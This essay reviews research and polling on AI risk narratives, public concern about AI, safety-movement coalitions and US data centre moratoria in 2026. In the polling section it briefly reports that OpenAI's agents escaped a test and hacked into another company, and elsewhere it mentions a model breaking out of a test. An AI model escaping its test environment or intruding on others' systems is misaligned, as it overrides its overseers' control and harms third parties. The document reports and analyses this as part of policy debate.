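If talk of extinction distracts ordinary people from AI's immediate harms, an experiment should be able to detect it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so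 that they would differ in topic but not tone. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if no headline had any effect, three or four of those tests would have looked significant by chance.

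| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, by about 7% of the scale in the first study. It did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only result that supports distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

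*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared uncontrollable AI also tended to worry more about misinformation and weak regulation. This is only a correlation, but we would expect the opposite if each person had a fixed amount of worry to divide up.

Still, a single set of headlines cannot show what years of coverage do. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while newspaper editors and legislators have limited space and time. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for AI and spends eight of them on superintelligence, two are left for everything else, even if every member is as worried about biased software as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University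 of Zurich announcement, Hoes was also careful to say that talk of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds a gap in each. For instance, critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the talk and the investment. Similarly, the $336 million took money from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have spent it there, and people who give money to prevent extinction might have given it to pandemic prevention instead.

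### A broader movement

Most of the 2026 arguments for a broader movement come from people who fear extinction. Transformer describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men, with signs that few passers-by would have understood. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, describes a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenage child is asking ChatGPT. Sherman wants the safety movement to "run full speed ahead" towards families like this. Extinction is still his main concern, but he thinks people have to come to it indirectly, through other worries.

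Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape them. He says a small group of experts can't match the industry's money, but it could ally itself with workers and parents, who have votes and their own reasons to be angry. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also wants people to see AI as something that affects their material lives, though preventing extinction is not its main purpose.

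Such an alliance has some intellectual basis. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that rights violations could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They think people who focus on extinction neglect this possibility because it is harder to model than an AI that escapes control. If they are right, some work on present harms reduces catastrophic risk directly, without having to bargain with allies.

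Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies on AI, organised a march in London on 28 February 2026 with PauseAI and the youth group Mad Youth Organise. A participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) put the crowd in the thousands, while the LessWrong essay gives about 300. The lower figure is less than the 1,800 people who signed a petition that stopped one data centre in Pennsylvania. The marchers asked for a pause, so PauseAI kept its demand while working with groups that had other causes, at least that day.

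A demand may be harder to keep in a bill than in a protest campaign. Anton Leicht, the commentator who described the spectrum of securitisation, told Transformer that a populist movement trying to address everybody's concerns would end up dropping extinction, because popular proposals are often poor policy. He would rather protect the field's reputation for expertise and the vague public support that regulation already has. Transformer replies that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so it may get into law only as part of a larger package.

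### Which remedies would carry over

Trippenbach and colleagues share some of Leicht's worry. They recommend approaching people through harms they already care about, starting with groups that are both concerned and politically active. One is educated city-dwellers who use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. Another is older, more affluent people, who worry more about future generations. They say campaigners should then present each harm as a sign that AI as a whole needs better rules, and ask for measures that address more than that one harm. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, campaigners could call for safety testing before release, independent audits, liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

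Whether these measures reduce catastrophic risk depends on details that few parents or workers would think to ask for. The table compares them with measures that mainly serve one purpose.

| Measure | Use against everyday harms | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows patterns, such as self-harm after long chatbot conversations | High if companies must also report incidents during internal use |
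| Outside audits | Can find bias or dangers to children | High if auditors can examine unreleased models and the company's security |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff expose known faults in a product | High, since staff are often the only witnesses to internal use |
| Testing before release | Keeps some harmful products off the market | Limited, because the model is already running inside the company |
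| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Limited, because no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Age limits and parental controls | Protect children | Almost none |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Helps people find new jobs | None |
| Limits on the computing power of training runs | Little | High if they bind every frontier developer |

Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent damage that would exceed what they own. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on removing the danger, although the rest of the world would gain ten times as much. Courts could narrow the gap by awarding damages for near misses, or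 a government could require insurance. Lawsuits over chatbots might usefully establish that developers are responsible for what their systems do, but they wouldn't solve this problem.

Narrow harms have led to broad laws before. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* cites Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram had shown her harmful content. Her father's campaign helped produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the material she saw, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But the Act grew by covering more kinds of online content and more ways of publishing it, while Britain's separate AI Bill has stalled. In the United States, Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits activists with getting cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but describes such victories as scattered responses to specific harms that do not address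 larger risks.

California's 2025 legislative session is more encouraging. It produced SB 243, the first state law on companion chatbots, and SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Public anger about chatbots may have made legislators more willing to pass both. But SB 53 was a separate bill, so its passage doesn't show that a law on children will lead to one on frontier models. The LessWrong essay, which relies heavily on these examples, calls the overlap between the two sets of safeguards its "least proven" claim.

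A rough calculation shows how much depends on that overlap. Suppose a campaign about extinction alone has a 5% chance of winning safeguards for frontier models, while a coalition has a 50% chance of winning some AI law. The coalition is the better choice if its law would include those safeguards more than 10% of the time. Now suppose that either campaign, if it fails, has another 20% chance of winning the safeguards later, perhaps after a warning shot, but that a law protecting only children would satisfy the public and remove this second chance. The extinction campaign then has a 24% chance overall, and the coalition does better only if its law would include the safeguards more than 28% of the time. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that symbolic measures could "pacify public concern" without giving institutions the capacity to do more.

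People in the coalition who worry about catastrophe can improve those odds by helping to draft the bills. A bill that requires companies to report serious incidents "involving users" would satisfy most parents, but it wouldn't cover a model breaking out of a test. Removing those two words would take nothing away from the parents, but companies have good reason to resist the change, and the parents might agree to put the words back in exchange for a stronger age limit.

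## What the public fears and what it says it would give up

The four views disagree about how strong public concern is, what it is directed at, what it changes, and whether earlier technologies help predict its effects. Opinion polls mainly help show how strong the concern is. They also give some idea of what voters choose when safety conflicts with cost or with staying ahead of China. Each camp can find a recent American poll to quote, partly because rewording a question can shift the result by 20 or 30 points.

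### The polls of September and October 2026

Three polling teams questioned Americans between 13 and 20 September, when AI was in the American news for alarming reasons. OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company, a researcher had publicly quit Anthropic because he feared AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of leading laboratories were calling for a slowdown.

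Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. 39% said AI was already having a negative effect on society, 11% said the effect was positive, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. The negative share was up from 36% in August and was the highest since the pollsters began asking in March, but the margin of error was 3 points, so the latest rise may be chance.

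CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times in early October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

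Three different poll results are all 73%, so the figure is easy to misuse. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, 73% think companies have done too little to prevent harm, and 73% put safe development above staying ahead of other countries. Only the third result, from Quinnipiac, is about extinction, with 73% fearing for human survival.

The timing may have raised some of these figures. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and people tend to rate a danger higher when they have just heard about it. Polls taken in a month with less AI news would show how much of September's concern lasts.

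### How one fear can measure 73% or 17%

The same belief about the risk of extinction from AI can count as alarm in one poll but not in another, because the questions differ. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, close to the estimate Rohin Shah gave on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020. They would probably tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. The London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity, and this person might call it moderate. But for The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026), 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June had to say whether extinction was likely, and someone who put the chance at 5% would have to say no.

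The share of people reported as fearing AI in Politico's results depends heavily on which answers a journalist counts. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) lists 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Together they make 63%, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. An editor who left out the moderate group could have used the same data to report that 37% see a significant risk or worse.

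The word "concerned" similarly covers both mild and strong worry. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, 69% were concerned about AI dominating humans, but that includes the 28% of respondents who were only "somewhat" concerned. In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 27% were somewhat concerned and 19% very concerned about AI ending the human race. The table lists these answers in order.

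| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Verasight | At least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans | 69% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Verasight | Very or extremely concerned about AI dominating humans | 41% |
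| Politico, in The Blaze | At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% |
| The Argument | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | Very concerned that AI will end the human race | 19% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

These polls also differ in date and sample, so wording doesn't explain every gap. But the Politico rows, which range from 17% to 63%, come from the same people on the same days.

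The conditions in a survey question matter too. The Future of Life Institute found that two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards, where "likely" meant a chance of at least 61%. Someone who is confident that companies will use proper safeguards can agree with this without being worried about AI. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which is a reason to read its conditions closely, but it defined "likely", which most of the other pollsters didn't.

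These figures measure different things, so none of them is the true one. The higher ones may be more relevant to the hopeful view, because people can want precautions against a catastrophe without expecting it, just as most people who insure their houses against fire don't expect a fire. The lower figures are a better guide to how many people believe the safety field's strongest warnings. A campaigner who quotes 73% as the share who expect extinction, or an opponent who quotes 17% as the share who worry about it, is misreading the question.

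The public may not mean by "safe" what a safety researcher would assume. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. When Civiqs asked why, people mainly wrote that AI gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it isn't regulated and controlled enough. Many of the 73% who want "safe and responsible" development may therefore want chatbots that give accurate information. This gives some support to sceptics of broad alarm.

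### Misuse, jobs and machines out of control

CBS and Quinnipiac both found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using it to harm others. Misuse includes cloning a grandmother's voice to steal her savings, but also catastrophic risks such as an attack on a power grid or a new disease. Polls rarely separate the two kinds, so these results don't show that the public is focused on the wrong danger.

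How people rank their other fears depends heavily on which ones the pollster lists. Anthropic gave Americans 20 possible harms and asked which ones concerned them personally. Job loss came first by a wide margin, with 64% at least somewhat worried about it. Travis M.'s study for the website Clearer Thinking, *What's scaring people about AI?*, listed 16, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. An earlier Politico poll asked people to choose their biggest concern as AI improves, and 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and only 21% jobs.

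Answers also depend on whether the question is about people's own lives. The Clearer Thinking study found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. When AP-NORC asked about the government's duties, around 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the workforce.

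The AP-NORC result is more encouraging for people who worry about loss of control than the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk finished last. Those tests compared themes against each other, while AP-NORC let people call everything important. It seems that most people consider keeping AI under control an obvious duty of government but are more likely to sign a petition about their jobs.

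Worried people have not necessarily taken on the safety field's picture of the future. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises a set of forecasts by AI experts and the public. On questions about what AI would be able to do, the two agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Yet the public was far gloomier about the results. Some 73% of experts thought AI would be good for how people do their jobs, against 23% of the public. The public seems to expect a weaker technology to do more damage, whereas the usual argument for catastrophic risk starts from AI becoming very powerful very quickly. (The Future of Life Institute did find that 49% expected AI better than any human within five years, so this too may depend on the question.)

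Support for rules may not depend on that argument. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested six measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis. People supported them whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The firm presented the measures as necessary because frontier companies were not taking safety seriously, a premise that makes the measures hard to oppose. If the result is right, though, campaigns don't need to spend money frightening people into supporting measures such as incident reports.

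### Whether concern has grown

Pew Research Center has asked the same question about AI in daily life since 2021, which makes its results safer to compare across years than those of polls whose questions changed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The June 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

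Nearly all of the rise came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The figure has hardly changed in the three years since, despite better models and louder warnings. But Pew asks about AI in daily life, and people can enjoy using AI at home while growing more afraid of what a laboratory might build. Pew also finished its 2026 survey in June, before September's warnings.

*Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share of people who say AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A comparison that starts in 2025 therefore shows an eight-point rise, even though concern has only returned to about its 2023 level.

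Opinion has changed much more among people aged 18 to 29, where the share who see more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Since the national figure is almost the same as in 2023, older adults must on average have become slightly less negative. Yet Civiqs found that AI use was highest among the youngest. Use has also grown among adults overall. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of all adults who had tried a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%.

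In a longer series of surveys from Research!America, respondents choose between two statements about AI. Between 2020 and 2026, the share who chose "tremendous potential to improve life" fell from about 52% to 43%, while the share who chose "significant risks" rose from about 33% to 49%. The risks the survey lists are lost jobs, lost privacy and abuse of data, so it measures everyday worries and has little to do with extinction.

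Comparing answers to different poll questions can suggest a false trend. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos found that 71% were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently", as BusinessWorld reported. In June 2026, they found that 53% feared it could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026). The 18-point difference doesn't show that concern fell, because the second question covered only the respondent's household rather than the whole country. Gallup asked the same question in both years and found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79%.

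YouGov asked about the end of the human race and Quinnipiac about a potential threat to human survival, so it would be a mistake to read the difference between their results, 46% and 73%, as a 27-point rise in fear of extinction. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the field by the research institute GovAI, warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

There is little sign that public concern about losing control of AI rose or fell sharply before 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded in late 2025 that concern was "holding steady", with about 60% of people worried in various polls. They also found that concern about particular harms such as job loss and deepfakes was growing, but found no strong evidence that concern about extinction was. If that is right, most of the work since 2023 to make people fear extinction has maintained the existing level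 of worry without adding much to it.

### Outside the United States

In the surveys that Stanford HAI collected, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average across countries was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. An American who is frightened of AI may therefore be more likely than an equally frightened Singaporean to doubt that a law would help.

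Elsewhere, hope and worry often go together. When Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, 52% said AI products made them nervous, and 59% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. Nervousness rose fastest in India, by 14 points in a year. People in North America and Europe were generally more nervous and less excited, while people in China and Indonesia were the most excited.

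Swedes were even more negative about AI's effects than people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, found this by working with the Seismic Foundation to repeat questions that Seismic had asked in the other five countries the year before. Swedes were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment, and also expected AI to make war, terrorism and crime worse. Health care was one of the few areas where they expected it to help.

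Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what kind of AI rules people want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. A proposal could put safety or innovation first, give authority to governments or to companies, and apply nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

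People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. In China the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance.

International rules were also more popular than national ones overall, but the Chinese preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. This weakens the hope that similar fears will lead people in different countries to demand the same limits. A British or German government could sign a treaty with its voters' support, but America and China matter most for any agreement on frontier models because most of the leading laboratories are there.

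### Choosing safety when it costs nothing

When asked to choose, 73% of Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In the same poll, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The remaining third or so were unsure or gave no answer.

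Support falls as the measure gets stricter. In Politico's poll that month, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Hardly anybody in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI altogether, so even in a month of alarming news, few people wanted the permanent freeze that Bostrom feared.

Most of the people CBS interviewed thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. This may not contradict the 73% that Reuters and Ipsos found in the same week, because CBS did not make people choose between speed and safety. Many voters presumably want both, and say safety when a pollster forces them to choose. "Safely and responsibly" also sounds better than "ahead", and few people will tell a stranger that they would put speed before responsibility.

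The preference for safety looks smaller when safety is one part of a package. If Lundgren and Tallberg randomly gave half the proposals a safety objective, their 12-point gap means that people chose a safety proposal over one that favoured innovation about 62% of the time. That is a clear majority, but well short of a 50-point lead. Other features of the proposals led some people to choose the innovation proposal, as the details of a real bill would.

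Neither kind of question reveals much about what people would sacrifice, because they can tell a pollster that slower AI would be good without giving up a product, paying a higher bill or waiting longer for a medicine. They may also imagine that the companies will pay for everything. And each person can picture the slowdown they would like best. A teacher might be thinking of the chatbot that writes her pupils' essays, and a truck driver of self-driving trucks, while neither is thinking of a tool they use themselves. Once a government specifies which systems it will slow and who will pay, some of the 55% will find that this isn't the policy they had in mind.

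Some people, though, see a slowdown as a gain. More than half of Americans fear that someone in their household could lose a job to AI. If they are right, slower AI development protects their income, and they would support it even if they dismissed the idea that AI could cause extinction. Their support could last even if prices rose, but it would go to any policy that protects jobs. A law against replacing office staff with AI would satisfy them without restricting the training of frontier models.

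### Attaching a price

Politico polled people on data centres, which are part of the AI business. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% would support a new one in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

A cost of $5 a month reduced the number of supporters by 38%. Raising it to $50 lost fewer additional supporters than the first $5 did. People seem to react strongly to having to pay anything at all, and less to the amount.

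This question put a price on the growth of AI rather than on restraint, so it doesn't measure what people would pay for safety. It does show how much support can fall when a price is attached. If support for a slowdown fell in the same proportion, the 55% who call it a good thing would become about 34% at $5 a month and 18% at $50. The real fall might be larger. It might also be much smaller, because people may be more willing to pay to avoid a danger than to get a data centre they only mildly favoured.

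Some safety measures would cost far more than others. If an outside audit of frontier models cost a company $100 million a year and the company had 100 million paying customers, passing on the whole cost would add $1 a year to each subscription. The 86% who support independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll would probably barely notice. A year's pause in training frontier models would cost investors a great deal and might delay things people badly want. When Anthropic asked Americans to choose their three greatest hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% included curing disease, more than any other option.

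Safety research is also cheap for each household. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so $5 a month from each would raise nearly $8 billion a year, more than 20 times the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. A government could pay for research without voters being willing to give up much, as long as they didn't punish it for the expense.

A better poll would randomly assign respondents to be told that the same slowdown would cost them nothing, $5 a month or $20 a month, or that it would delay new medicines by a year. Comparing the groups would show how much support remains under each condition. The poll should also name a specific measure, such as a limit on training runs above a certain size, so that all respondents are judging the same policy. Until pollsters do this, the September polls are good evidence that Americans would permit precautions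 that require little sacrifice, but weak evidence that they would support a pause that requires a lot.

### How much AI matters to voters

The Argument also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. By its count, 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue.

In this poll, voters who believed AI will probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as an important issue. If 27% of voters think extinction is likely and 25% think so without ranking AI in their top two issues, only about 2% do both, which is around 7% of those who expect extinction. The other 4% of voters who rank AI highly make up between 5% and 6% of the 73% who don't expect extinction. Because the figures are rounded, the two groups may not differ at all.

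This weakens the case for raising salience by spreading belief in extinction. Many people who say extinction is likely may hold the belief loosely, as one contributor to the debate over Grace's essay suspected. Others may believe it but think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared for his job and brought up *The Terminator*, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A voter like him might need to hear about a remedy more than another danger.

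The same pattern appears abroad. When Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. On AI, those elites are somewhat less keen on caution than the public is. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else.

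Some of this may have changed since June, because The Argument's poll came before the summer's disclosures about AI agents. The Argument's political data director, Lakshya Jain, thought opinion could move quickly once a danger became real to people, and he compared it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had done it. Consistent with his view that experience matters more than warnings, voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

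The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 are the next test. AI is already a campaign issue, mostly because of fights over data centres. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that AI billionaires, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, have put tens of millions of dollars into electing industry-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. These donors evidently think the outcome matters, even if most voters are more concerned about other issues.

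Voters who care about AI may not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI. Concern about AI can't easily decide an election if most people don't trust one party more than the other to handle it.

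Concern about AI can still matter in a close race. Suppose 6% of voters treat AI as a top issue and would otherwise split evenly between two candidates. If one candidate promises strict rules for frontier laboratories and these voters split 4 to 2 in that candidate's favour, the margin moves by two points. But a candidate who wins that way will probably have talked about electricity bills and jobs as well, and nobody will be able to tell from the vote count which promise decided the result.

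## Whether opposition lands on the AI that matters for catastrophic risk

Four questions help show whether a restriction is aimed at the wrong target. Does it apply to the most capable models, or only to weaker ones? Does it apply to training and internal use? Does it bind careless firms as tightly as careful ones? Can a company escape it by moving the work to another state or country?

Data centres, where companies train and run AI, have drawn more organised opposition in the United States than any other part of the industry. In theory they seem like a good target, because no company can train a frontier model without one.

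### What people have against data centres

An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026 found that 66% opposed building new data centres in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans did not want one nearby. Opposition ranged from 69% in cities to 78% in the countryside.

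These results are hard to reconcile with the Politico poll, in which more people supported a nearby data centre than opposed one. Wording may explain part of the difference, but opinion has also turned further against local data centres. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* cites an August 2026 survey of registered voters in which 4% would strongly support a data centre in their area, down from 13% a year earlier.

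Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centres are local. In a June poll by Reuters (2026) and Ipsos, 77% worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties. In CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, most people expected data centres to harm the environment and local resources, though few claimed to know much about them. The newsletter Interconnected tracked 37 local moratoria and found that officials most often cited zoning, then community opposition, then the effect on water and energy.

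Many people do worry about the larger dangers. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. But residents who dislike a data centre can go to a council meeting and vote against it, whereas there is no public hearing before a training run. Many people who fear AI hacking therefore campaign against data centres for using too much water.

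### What the pauses cover

Texas matters most, because analysts expect it to supply at least a quarter of the American capacity that opens by 2030. On 3 August 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the state's electricity grid. The same day the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. (A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, which is enough for somewhere between 750,000 and a million homes.)

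The pause had large gaps. The law firm Linklaters pointed out that it did not apply to data centres already operating. Smaller ones could still connect to the grid, and a company with its own power plant did not need it. The audit covered 250 to 300 of the more than 1,800 projects in the queue. ERCOT had already planned to check them, Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

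On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, which should have covered projects with their own gas turbines. Campaigners soon noticed that the agency was still approving some construction permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's opponent in the November election, predicted that he would end the pause the day after the vote. He lost to her on 3 November, and ten days later his office sent the notice ending the permit pause (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

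The grid pause has lasted longer than the permit pause. As of 28 November, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted it. Regulators are due to discuss the audit on 17 December. Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January, which would last until the legislature passes stricter rules.

New York acted first. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul paused new environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, and in early December that bill was on its way to her desk, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. But New York has very little to stop. It has nine large data centres with a combined 205 megawatts, compared with 17,378 megawatts in Virginia, according to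 Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*.

Most restrictions are local. By one count, more than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centres. In the November elections voters approved 38 local measures against them, and only Harwood, North Dakota, voted to allow one, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has promised a statewide pause. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but the governor vetoed it.

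Unlike the state pauses, the federal proposal makes the end of its moratorium depend on rules for AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", as Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* quotes it. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump strongly supports data centres and could veto the bill.

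### How much training they would delay

Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) gives the most useful independent estimate of how much data centre capacity pauses would delay. The firm expects the United States to add 121 gigawatts between 2027 and 2030. A new Texas pause that lasted until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5% of that. If pauses lasted a year longer, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Most of the missing capacity would open during 2030, and slow construction delays far more capacity than the pauses do.

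The effect is small because most moratoria stop only projects that still need approval, and just 16% of the capacity Rystad expects still needs it. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, are more worried about the later years. They find that in the 20 largest states, builders have already started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027, but on little of the capacity expected in 2028. They call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to the American build-out.

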